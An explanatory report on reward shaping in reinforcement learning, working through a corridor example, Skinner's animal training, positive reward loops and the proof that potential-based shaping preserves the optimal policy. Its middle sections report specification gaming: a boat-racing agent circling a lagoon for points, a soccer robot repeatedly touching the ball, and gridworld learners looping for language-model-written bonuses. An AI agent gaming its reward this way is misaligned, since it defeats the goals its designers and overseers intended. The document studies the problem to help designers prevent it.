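# Reward shaping with subgoals: potential functions, policy invariance, and rewards given by people

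## Reinforcement learning, delayed rewards and what shaping adds

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer rewards intermediate progress as well as the main goal, so that the program learns faster how to reach that goal. A typical candidate is a robot arm that succeeds only after it has reached for, grasped and placed an object. The technique has a precursor in animal training and a mathematical theory that dates from 1999. People also use it more loosely, by watching a learner and giving the rewards themselves, but the theory fits this practice much less well.

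### A task and its values

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities T for each next state after an action, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. R(s, a, s′) is the number the learner receives when action a takes it from state s to state s′. We call R the task reward because it defines the main goal.

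*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 theory, uses a task small enough to work out by hand. A learner stands in a corridor with positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a goal beyond position 4. Each move left or right gives a reward of −1, except the move from position 4 into the goal, which gives 100 and ends the attempt. From position 1 the learner can only move right.

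A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it may pick at random. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 1, a learner that walks straight from position 1 to the goal has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. With γ = 0.9, the same walk has a return of 70.19, because the 100 arrives three steps after the first reward and is discounted to 72.9. Discounting also keeps the sums finite. If a learner paces between positions 1 and 2 forever, its return falls without limit when γ = 1 but is −10 when γ = 0.9. The corridor figures below use γ = 1 to keep the numbers round.

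Under a given policy, V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Q(s, a) is therefore the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. An optimal policy has the highest V that any policy can reach in every state. V∗ and Q∗ are the values under an optimal policy, and choosing the action with the largest Q∗ in each state is optimal. At position 2, for example, Q∗ is 98 for a move right and 96 for a move left. The values differ by 2 because moving left adds two steps, one back and one to return to position 2.

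A policy that tosses a fair coin at positions 2, 3 and 4 does worse, though it does get there:

| Starting position | V∗ (always right) | V (coin toss) | Average moves to the goal (coin toss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 85 | 16 |
| 2 | 98 | 86 | 15 |
| 3 | 99 | 89 | 12 |
| 4 | 100 | 94 | 7 |

### Why a distant reward teaches slowly

The learner starts without a view of the corridor from above, which would show it which way to go, so it has to estimate the values from the rewards it collects.

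Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate at the new position. Suppose all estimates start at zero and each update replaces the old estimate completely. Until the learner first enters the goal, every move earns −1, so the estimates for left and right both fall. They can steer the learner towards moves it has tried less often, but they don't indicate that the right-hand end of the corridor is better.

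Then it steps into the goal, and only the estimate for "right at position 4" changes, jumping to 100. On the second trip, the move from 3 to 4 leads to a position with a known value, so "right at position 3" becomes 99. The third trip corrects the estimate for position 2, and the fourth corrects the one for position 1, to 97. Any noisy task requires smaller updates, and a learner that makes them needs many more trips.

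There are two delays, one before the first success and another while the effect of that success spreads back to the start. Neither matters much in a corridor this short, but the wait for a first success grows with the square of the length when the learner moves at random. A corridor of 100 positions takes 10,000 moves on average, while a direct walk takes 100. The wait is far longer if a wrong choice at any position sends the learner back to the beginning. With 20 such positions, a learner that chooses by coin toss needs about two million moves on average to get through once.

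Shaping addresses both delays by giving some reward earlier. The designer writes a second function F(s, a, s′), the shaping reward, trains the learner on the sum R + F, and judges the finished policy by R alone. In the corridor, F might give a reward of 10 on each arrival at position 3. Position 3 is a subgoal, an intermediate state or achievement on the way to the main goal. A learner that moves at random from position 1 gets there after 4 moves on average, compared with 16 for the goal, so it has a reward to learn from much sooner. The direct walk now receives a total of 107 in training, but its score under R alone is still 97.

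The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) splits the theory of shaping into two problems. The first is whether a solution to the altered task, with reward R + F, also solves the original task, with reward R. The second is whether the altered task is easier to learn. There are firm results on the first problem, under stated conditions. There are fewer on the second, and they mostly concern particular constructions, even though the purpose of shaping is to speed up learning. The first problem arises even in the corridor, where a learner could earn the bonus of 10 repeatedly by stepping back from position 3 and returning.

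### Where the word comes from

The word "shaping" comes from psychology. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), B. F. Skinner explained to general readers how to train a dog at home. He wrote that reinforcement lets a trainer shape behaviour "almost as a sculptor shapes a lump of clay". By reinforcement he meant a reward that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur.

Skinner's first exercise is to get a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. The trainer begins by pairing the click of a small noisemaker with food, until the click works as a reward by itself. The trainer needs the click because food takes time to deliver, and by Skinner's account a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect. The trainer first clicks for any movement at all, then only for a turn towards the cupboard, then only for a step nearer, and then only for a movement that brings the nose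 close to the handle. If the trainer holds back for too long at one stage, the dog may lose what it has learned, and the trainer has to teach it again. Skinner put the whole exercise at five minutes or less, even for a beginner.

The usual technical name for this is successive approximation. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (2020) defines shaping as "the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response", where "differential" means that only some versions of the behaviour earn the reward.

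The practice of shaping is slightly older than the word. *The World's First Look at Shaping*, by Peterson, reports that apparatus delivered all the rewards in Skinner's experiments until 1943, when he first shaped an animal by hand. In a Minneapolis flour mill, he and his students Keller Breland and Norman Guttman taught a pigeon to knock a wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley. Skinner recalls in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022) that the result amazed them, and that Breland gave up a promising career in psychology to train animals commercially.

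Peterson believes that Skinner had probably never trained a dog this way when he wrote his confident instructions for doing so. A writer from *LOOK* magazine tested him by asking him to teach a Dalmatian called Agnes to run up a wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall and rewarded Agnes for jumping to higher and higher stripes, and within 20 minutes she was running up it. One dog is weak evidence for a general method, and Peterson adds that Dalmatians jump readily and that the stripes may have given Agnes something to aim at. But the method has lasted, and zoos now use it to prepare animals for veterinary care.

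Reinforcement learning adopted the idea of rewarding partial progress, but it differs from Skinner's procedure in two ways. First, Skinner's trainer keeps moving the standard, so a glance at the cupboard earns the dog food in the first minute but nothing in the third. In the classical theory, F is a fixed function, so the same transition earns the same amount throughout training. Second, Skinner's dog has no separate task reward. It receives only food and clicks, and the target exists only in the trainer's mind. Sometimes the trainer has no target in mind either. Skinner describes a busy mother who shapes her child towards behaviour she does not want, because she answers only when the child raises its voice, gets used to the new level, and then answers only louder calls.

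### Adding to a reward and replacing it

The word "shaping" is so suggestive that people apply it to almost any change in what a learner experiences during training, but the theory covers much less. Bahrpeyma's review counts a method as shaping only if it keeps the task reward R and adds something to it. Other writers define the categories differently, but which guarantees apply depends on what happens to R.

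If the reward is replaced, the learner no longer trains on R. In the corridor, the designer would delete the −1s and the 100 and instead reward the learner with the output of a model that predicts an observer's approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, usually works this way. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's predictions. Whether such a substitute preserves the best policy for R is a well-posed question only once someone specifies how the substitute relates to R.

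A designer can also change the timing of the reward while keeping its total the same, which is called redistribution. The direct walk through the corridor earns 97 at the end of four moves, but the designer could instead give 24.25 after each move. A related method, relabelling, changes the goal after an attempt. If an attempt stops early at position 3, the learner can score it as though position 3 had been the goal, and so learn something from a failure.

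A designer can also leave every reward unchanged and change the sequence of tasks, which is called a curriculum. The learner might start at position 4 until it reliably steps into the goal, then at position 3, and so on back to position 1. This shortens the wait for the first success from 16 random moves to 7. It resembles Skinner's method at least as closely as a bonus does, since the difficulty rises as the learner improves. But R is the same throughout and there is no F, so theorems about F do not apply.

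All of these can help with a distant reward, and one system may combine several. Shaping differs from the others because R remains available as an independent check. If the bonuses teach the learner a bad policy, the designer can find out by scoring that policy on R.

### Three assumptions

The standard theory of shaping rests on three assumptions, and each applies differently when a person gives the rewards. In this report, a teacher is a person who gives rewards, and evaluative feedback means the rewards and punishments a teacher gives to change a learner's behaviour.

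The theory assumes that someone knows the main goal and has written it down as a task reward. The corridor meets this condition because its rewards of −1 and 100 are defined before any shaping starts. A teacher, like Skinner's dog trainer, may have a goal in mind but no written R, so the learner can learn about the goal only from the teacher's feedback.

It also assumes that the shaping rewards are differences of a potential function, which gives each state a number, usually an estimate of how promising the state is. The learner gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher number and loses reward when it moves to a state with a lower one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults in shaping to bonuses without this form, and showed how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals. People seldom give rewards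 this way. A teacher may praise a step forward, say nothing about a step back, and stop giving praise once the learner should know what to do.

The remaining assumption is that added rewards should speed up learning without changing the best policy. Ng and colleagues proved that rewards derived from a potential function leave the best policy unchanged, a property called policy invariance. However, a teacher often gives feedback in order to change the best policy, because the existing rewards favour behaviour that the teacher does not want.

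## Why plain bonuses for subgoals can mislead a learner

A bonus for progress can change which policy is best, even when it rewards only sensible moves. Klassen shows this in the corridor by adding a bonus of 3 for every step right except the last. Each of those steps now gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2. A step left still gives −1, and the move from position 4 into the goal still gives 100.

The bonus is meant to draw the learner towards the goal, but a learner that steps from position 1 to position 2 and back earns 2 − 1 = 1 and can repeat the trip. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. Under the task reward alone, the same trip earns −2.

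### When the loop beats the goal

Without discounting, the loop wins easily, because its total grows without limit and the walk to the goal earns 106 once. With a discount factor below 1 both totals are finite. A learner that shuttles between positions 1 and 2 forever receives

2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + …

Each round trip is worth 2 − γ when it begins and starts two moves after the previous one, so the discounted sum of endless round trips is (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²). The direct walk is worth 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³.

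| Discount factor γ | Shuttling between 1 and 2 | Walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 103 |
| 0.995 | 101 | 104 |
| 0.999 | 501 | 106 |

Going to the goal is the better policy at a discount factor of 0.99 but much worse at 0.999, and both values are common. The two policies are worth the same at just above 0.995. At 0.999, the best policy for the altered task is slightly better still, worth about 504: the learner walks right to position 4, one move from the goal, steps back to 3, and repeats.

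Whether a bonus misleads the learner also depends on its size. Ignoring discounting, a round trip earns the bonus minus 2, so a bonus of 1 would do no harm here. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 3 is safe, but a bonus of 5 gives shuttling a return of 151 and the direct walk 109. The corridor's designer can calculate which bonuses are safe because the penalty for a wasted move is known. Many tasks give no reward or penalty before the goal, so even a tiny bonus gives the loop a positive return, though discounting may still make it worth less than reaching the goal.

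A time limit caps the reward from looping but doesn't remove the incentive to loop. Suppose each attempt stops after 100 moves and γ = 1. Shuttling throughout earns 50, less than the 106 for a direct walk. But a learner that knows how many moves remain can earn 154 in training by shuttling for 96 moves and then walking to the goal, arriving on the last move allowed. This scores only 1 under the task reward, compared with 97 for the direct walk.

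These comparisons concern the best policy, but a learner can get stuck in a loop even when the best policy is to leave it. Suppose a Q-learning learner with γ = 0.99 starts with all estimates at zero and always picks the action with the highest estimate. If it tries left first at position 2, the estimate for left becomes −1 + 0.99 × 2 = 0.98, while the estimate for right is still zero. It therefore goes left again, and the estimate climbs towards 49. It never tries right, so it never finds the 100. Occasional random moves can get it out of the loop, which is one reason practical learners make them.

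### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

The corridor is a simplified version of a real case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021).

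As with the +3 bonus, the learner gains reward on every circle, because it earns reward while the bicycle heads towards the goal and loses nothing while it heads away. The learner also had to keep the bicycle upright, which made circling more attractive because a bicycle is very stable on circles of a certain radius. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined task, so the circling came from a fault in an early reward function rather than a limit on what the learner could do.

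Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, describes a soccer robot rewarded for scoring goals, with an added reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score. Parr gives no figures, but small bonuses could add up to more than a large reward. If a goal were worth 100 points and a touch 1, a robot that touched the ball twice a second would collect the equivalent of a goal every 50 seconds, without the risk of missing.

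The best-known case is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent was trained on the video game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course, although most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

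Whether this counts as shaping is debatable. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article on agents that exploit the wording of their objective, calls the points a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That is fair if finishing the race is the main goal and the targets are steps towards it. But OpenAI's researchers used the game's own score, assuming it reflected the aim of finishing, and added no bonus. In the terms of the previous section, they replaced the task reward, and this affects the remedy. Removing the ball bonus still leaves the soccer robot with a reward for goals, whereas removing the points for targets in CoastRunners leaves no direct reward for getting round the course.

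The boat's loop also took some skill, because the agent had to match its laps to the targets. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may exploit a slightly wrong reward in an intricate way that a weaker one would miss. A bonus that is harmless with one learner may therefore cause trouble with a better one. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have kept the agent from circling. This is plausible, since a person watching would notice the fires, but the article reports no test of it.

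### Paying every time, paying once, and paying for progress

The soccer robot and the boat collected a bonus on every visit. The corridor's bonus of 10 at position 3 has the same fault, because the learner gains a net 8 each time it steps back and returns. In each case, the loop forms around the place or event that triggers the bonus.

The bicycle earned a bonus for progress but did not lose it when it retreated. With such a bonus, a learner can collect reward by looping anywhere it can move both forwards and backwards. The designer can fix this by subtracting as much for retreat as the bonus adds for progress. If a step left in the corridor carries an extra penalty of 3, the round trip between positions 1 and 2 totals −2 again, as it does under the task reward. Potential functions turn this fix into a general rule.

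A designer can also give each bonus only once per episode (one attempt at the task). The first arrival at position 3 earns 10 and later arrivals earn nothing, so the loop is no longer profitable. The program that computes the reward has to record whether it has already given the bonus. The learner's state should also include that record, because otherwise the same move from the same position will earn 10 on one occasion and nothing on another.

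Even a once-only bonus can change which route is best. Suppose a side passage leads from position 1 to the goal in two moves, skipping positions 2, 3 and 4. With γ = 1, the passage is worth −1 + 100 = 99 under the task reward, and the corridor is worth 97. A single bonus of 10 at position 3 raises the corridor's value to 107 and leaves the passage at 99, so a learner that trains on the sum will take the longer route. The same fault can appear without the side passage. A learner that starts at position 4 with the bonus still unclaimed does best to walk back to position 3, collect the 10 and return, for a total of 108, instead of stepping straight into the goal for 100.

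If each bonus can be earned only once, however, the loss in task return is bounded. Suppose the bonuses in an episode are never negative and add up to at most B. The best policy in training earns at least as much total reward, bonuses included, as the best policy for the task. It can collect at most B more in bonuses, so its task return is at most B lower. In the side-passage example, B is 10 and the actual loss is 2. Repeated bonuses have no such bound unless discounting or a time limit provides one. A designer who must use plain bonuses can therefore limit the loss by giving each bonus only once and keeping the total small, but this gives the learner a weaker signal.

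### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, and some of that code contains the old mistakes. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a shaped reward function from a description of each task. They then trained learners with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in 13 simulated environments, mostly with 10 runs per condition. Nine of the environments are small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, the learner has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the task reward comes only at the end.

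The researchers compared four ways of supplying the bonuses, along with a general-purpose bonus for novelty. In the "revised" condition, Haiku saw the results of short training runs and could rewrite its code up to three times. The table gives success rates over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes.

| Task | No shaping | Haiku, first attempt | Haiku, revised | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
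| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On DoorKey-8×8, learners without bonuses rarely succeeded, while those with good bonuses solved the task. On FourRooms, every set of bonuses did worse than none, and the hand-written set did worst of the four. Wang and colleagues do not trace the losses on LavaGap and FourRooms to loops, and the LavaGap runs varied widely. Still, the results on these two tasks suggest that a plausible bonus can hurt learning.

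The loop is obvious with one reward function for DoorKey-8×8, which gave 0.02 for every forward step. The learner walked in circles collecting this reward and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this "reward flooding". With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of forward steps is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal.

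Another of Haiku's functions combined one-time and per-step rewards. It gave 0.2 once for picking up the key and 0.25 once for opening the door, but also 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, which adds up to 1 over 100 steps. Learners succeeded in 29% of episodes in a short test. Haiku's first revision replaced the reward for holding the key with one for getting further across the grid than before, so learners could not be rewarded twice for covering the same ground. Success in the test rose to 67%. After two more revisions and full training, it reached 99%, though some of that last gain may come from training for 3,000 episodes instead of the 500 used in the tests.

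The choice of bonuses can largely determine whether a learner succeeds. Researchers trained learners on DoorKey-8×8 with five of Haiku's functions, using the same five random seeds for each. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an interval from 66% to 100%, while luck in training accounted for almost none.

A loop can be detected because the learner's reward is high while its success rate is low. Wang and colleagues built an automatic check that raised a warning when average reward exceeded 0.5 and success was below 20%. However, a learner halfway through training can show the same pattern if it has mastered the key and the door but not yet the goal. On KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched the check off. They suspect that false alarms had prompted Haiku to spoil good code, but the comparison used only three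 runs.

Revising the code mattered less in a further experiment, where the first prompt described the environment fully and advised one-time milestones instead of bonuses that accumulate. Haiku's first attempts then reached 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8, and its revised code reached 94.6%. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between first and revised code was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. One of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 99.5% on DoorKey-8×8 at the first attempt. The advice about milestones doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the fuller prompt also cleared up misunderstandings about what the actions do.

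Rewarding each milestone only once stops the learner from circling back to collect the same bonus, but it can still change which route the learner learns to take, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Success rates would not reveal this, because a learner that reaches the goal by a needlessly long route still counts as a success.

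## Potential functions and the proof that they leave the best policy unchanged

The general form of the corridor's fix, in which retreats cost as much as advances earn, is called potential-based shaping. A move from state s to state s′ earns the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is the potential of state s and γ is the task's own discount factor. The reward depends only on the states at the two ends of the move, whichever action the learner took to get from one to the other.

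Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards based on a potential function never changes the best policy. They also showed that no other kind of added reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every task. In 1975, Porteus had already established a result similar to the first, under the name "transformation method", according to the online notes *Reward Shaping* (2023).

We can repair the corridor by giving positions 1 to 4 potentials of −12, −9, −6 and −3, and the goal a potential of 0. With γ = 1, shaping adds 3 for each step right and subtracts 3 for each step left, as in the earlier fix. Including the task reward, a step right earns 2 unless it reaches the goal, and a step left loses 4. The direct walk totals 109, which is its task return of 97 plus 12 from shaping.

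### Adding up the rewards along a path

Suppose a learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to the potential of every state between the first and the last. After n moves, the whole sum has collapsed to

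γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Mathematicians call this telescoping. If the attempt ends in a state with potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). If the attempt never ends, the total is still −Φ(s₀) as long as γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) then shrinks towards zero. Either way, the total depends only on where the learner started. Every policy that starts from position 1 therefore receives 12 on top of its task return, so the policy with the best task return also has the best combined return.

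This argument applies to each path separately, so it needs no assumption about how the learner chooses its moves or how much it can see. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) relies on this for a learner that crosses a grid while seeing only a small area around itself. The 1999 theorem concerns policies that act on the full state, but the shaping rewards still telescope when the learner has a partial view.

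### The proof one move at a time

Klassen reproduces a different proof, which shows what happens to the value of each action. It starts from the Bellman equation, which relates the optimal value of an action to the optimal values one move later:

Q∗(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q∗(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again:

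Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The last Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every next action. The middle terms are the shaping reward F. If Q′(s, a) stands for Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for a task with reward R + F. When γ is below 1 and the rewards and potentials are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so Q′ gives the optimal action values of the shaped task. Klassen notes that the case γ = 1 needs separate treatment of the final state. Within each state, shaping shifts the values of all actions by the same amount, so the action with the highest value stays the same.

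At position 2, for example, the optimal values under the task reward are 98 for right and 96 for left. Subtracting the potential of −9 gives 107 and 105. Calculating from the shaped rewards gives the same values. A step right gives a reward of 2 and leads to position 3, which now has a value of 105, while a step left gives a reward of −4 and leads to position 1, which now has a value of 109.

The gap between the two actions is still 2. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. It is also unchanged, because Q and V both shift by Φ(s).

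### Every policy keeps its place

The proof also works for policies that are not optimal. If we replace the maximum with the policy's average over next actions, the same algebra shows that the policy's values also shift by Φ(s). The table compares the direct walk with the coin-tossing policy from earlier, with γ = 1.

| Position | Φ | Always right: task | Always right: shaped | Coin toss: task | Coin toss: shaped |
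|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | 97 | 109 | 85 | 97 |
| 2 | −9 | 98 | 107 | 86 | 95 |
| 3 | −6 | 99 | 105 | 89 | 95 |
| 4 | −3 | 100 | 103 | 94 | 97 |

From position 1, the direct walk is better by 12 under either reward. Shaping therefore preserves the order of all policies and the differences between their returns. This matters because learners often don't reach the best policy. A policy that falls 2 short of the best total in training also falls 2 short of the best task return.

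If each attempt starts in a random state, shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting states. No policy can affect that average, so the ranking of policies still doesn't change.

The converse also holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a change of reward shifts the returns of all paths from a state s by the same constant k if and only if the change is a potential difference with Φ(s) = −k.

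### What a loop earns

A loop earns no shaping reward when γ = 1. The theorem is often explained by saying that loops never earn any, but Bahrpeyma points out that this is not true in general. With γ = 0.999, the step from position 1 to position 2 earns 0.999 × (−9) + 12 = 3.009, and the step back earns 0.999 × (−12) + 9 = −2.988. After discounting the second step, the round trip earns about 0.024.

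In general, a learner that starts at s₀ and returns there after n moves earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is positive whenever the potential of s₀ is negative. If the learner could stand still at position 1, it would earn 0.012 each time it did so.

These small gains never make looping worthwhile. The first round trip between positions 1 and 2 earns 0.024, and discounting makes each later trip worth slightly less, so endless round trips earn exactly 12 in total. Walking directly to the goal also earns 12 in shaping rewards. A learner that makes one round trip first gains 0.024 but delays the walk by two moves, and discounting over those two moves reduces the walk's 12 by the same 0.024.

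| Policy from position 1, γ = 0.999 | Task return | Shaping rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 96.7 | 12 | 108.7 |
| One round trip, then walk to the goal | 94.5 | 12 | 106.5 |
| Shuttle between 1 and 2 forever | −1,000 | 12 | −988 |

With the plain bonus of 3 and the same discount factor, shuttling forever was worth 501 and the direct walk 106.

The guarantee depends on penalizing falls in potential as well as rewarding rises. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus without the penalty, equal to any rise in potential and zero otherwise. Before discounting, this bonus adds up to the sum of the rises around a loop, which is positive whenever the potential varies. In their grid, where the potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, going back and forth between two neighbouring cells took six actions, including turns, and gave a total bonus of about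 0.118. Repeating this forever at γ = 0.99 gives a return of about 2, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 learners trained with this bonus learned the task.

Even with a proper potential difference, a single shaping reward can have the wrong sign. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that when potentials are negative, a small enough step away from the goal earns a positive shaping reward. The corridor's steps are too large for this at γ = 0.999, but at γ = 0.7 the step from position 2 back to position 1 earns 0.7 × (−12) + 9 = 0.6. When potentials are positive, a small step toward the goal can earn a negative shaping reward. The right policy still earns the highest total reward, but a learner at the start of training has only single rewards to learn from.

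### Why no other form is safe in every task

The other half of the theorem concerns shaping rewards that are not potential differences. For any such F, there is some choice of transition probabilities and task reward for which adding F changes the best policy. Ng and colleagues wrote that any other change "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", meaning the Markov decision process that describes the task. (They exempt multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, which never changes the order of policies.)

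The proof constructs a small task in which F changes the best policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives a version of this proof while extending the theorem to games with several players. With one player, the task has a start, a stopover and an end, and the learner earns nothing after reaching the end. From the start, one action leads straight to the end, and another leads to the stopover, from which the learner moves on to the end.

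Let Δ be the extra shaping reward for going by way of the stopover:

Δ = F(start, stopover) + γF(stopover, end) − F(start, end)

If Δ were zero for every choice of start and stopover, F would be a potential difference, with Φ(s) = −F(s, end). So if F is not a potential difference, Δ is nonzero for some choice. For that choice, let the task reward be Δ/2 for the direct move and zero for every other move. Under the task reward alone, the direct route is worth Δ/2 and the stopover route is worth zero. Under the sum of the two rewards, the stopover route is worth Δ − Δ/2 = Δ/2 more than the direct route. Shaping therefore changes the best policy from the direct route to the stopover route if Δ is positive, and from the stopover route to the direct route if Δ is negative.

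For example, suppose F gives 10 for arriving at the stopover and 0 otherwise. Then Δ is 10, and the task reward for the direct move is 5. Under the task reward alone, the direct route earns 5 and the route through the stopover earns 0. Adding F raises the stopover route's total to 10, so it becomes the better route.

Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task without contradicting the theorem. In the corridor with γ = 1, for example, a plain bonus of 1 for each step right except the last does no harm, although it is not a potential difference. With the bonus, the rewards are 0 for those steps, −1 for a step left and 100 for reaching the goal. Halving the task reward and adding the potential differences for Φ = −51.5, −51, −50.5, −50 and 0 gives the same rewards. Neither halving the reward nor adding these differences changes the order of the policies.

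With a bonus of 3, the same calculation multiplies the task reward by −½, so among policies that reach the goal, slower ones score higher.

Skalse and Abate (2022) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in one known environment, two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The changes are adding potential differences, multiplying the reward by a positive number, and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

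Suppose the floor at position 2 is icy, so that a step right succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the learner where it was. Adding 5 to the reward for a success and subtracting 5 for a slip averages to zero, so every policy's expected return stays the same. But if the step actually succeeds nine times in ten, the same adjustments add an average of 4 per attempt. At γ = 1, a learner could then increase its return by repeatedly stepping back to position 1 and crossing the ice again.

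The 1999 proof allows for the possibility that any state leads to any other, but a designer may know that some moves are impossible, such as jumping across a grid world. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that this knowledge does not help much. Potential differences are still the only additions that are safe for every task reward and every possibility the designer has not ruled out, provided that the learner might be able to choose between the states it can reach next. A designer who knows that the world is a grid but not where the walls are therefore has no more freedom than before.

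Knowing the task reward helps, as the corridor shows, and designers who use shaping normally know it. A potential difference is useful to them in practice because they don't need to check it against the rest of the task.

### Discounting, limits and endings

The telescoping sum leaves the best policy alone only under certain conditions, and programs can easily break them.

F must use the same discount factor as the return. Parr remarks that people sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The potentials of the states along the way then no longer cancel completely, and the learner gains a little for spending time in states with high potential. Suppose moves in the corridor have zero reward, reaching the goal gives a reward of only 5, and the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 0 at the goal. At γ = 0.999, the direct walk earns about 5.0 in total, while walking to position 4 and then pacing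 between positions 4 and 3 forever earns about 7.5. With the discount factor restored, both routes earn exactly 0 in shaping rewards, so the direct walk is better because it earns the 5 for reaching the goal.

If an attempt can go on forever, the potential must also stay within fixed limits, or γⁿΦ(sₙ) may never shrink to zero. For example, an endless corridor could have positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, where position k has potential 1/γᵏ. A learner that walks right forever from position 0 earns 0 in total shaping reward, while one that stays put earns −1. A task with finitely many states cannot have this problem.

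Shaping can change the best policy when an attempt stops after n moves, because the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the sum and the learner's choices affect which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a learner can step into either of two final states from a state with potential 0. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the learner receives 900 in training for entering the first state and 109 for entering the second. It chooses the first, despite the lower task reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

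The remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. The learner gives back a state's potential when it leaves that state, but it never leaves a final state, so it would keep any nonzero potential there. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward for the final move instead, but found that this doesn't work, because differences in potential between the states just before the end can cause the same fault.

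With γ = 1, the potential at the end of an episode can be any constant, provided that it is the same for all endings. Klassen's version of the corridor has potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and a goal potential of 9, which is harmless without discounting. With discounting, a goal potential of 9 adds 9γⁿ to the return of a learner that arrives after n moves, which favours arriving early over arriving late or never.

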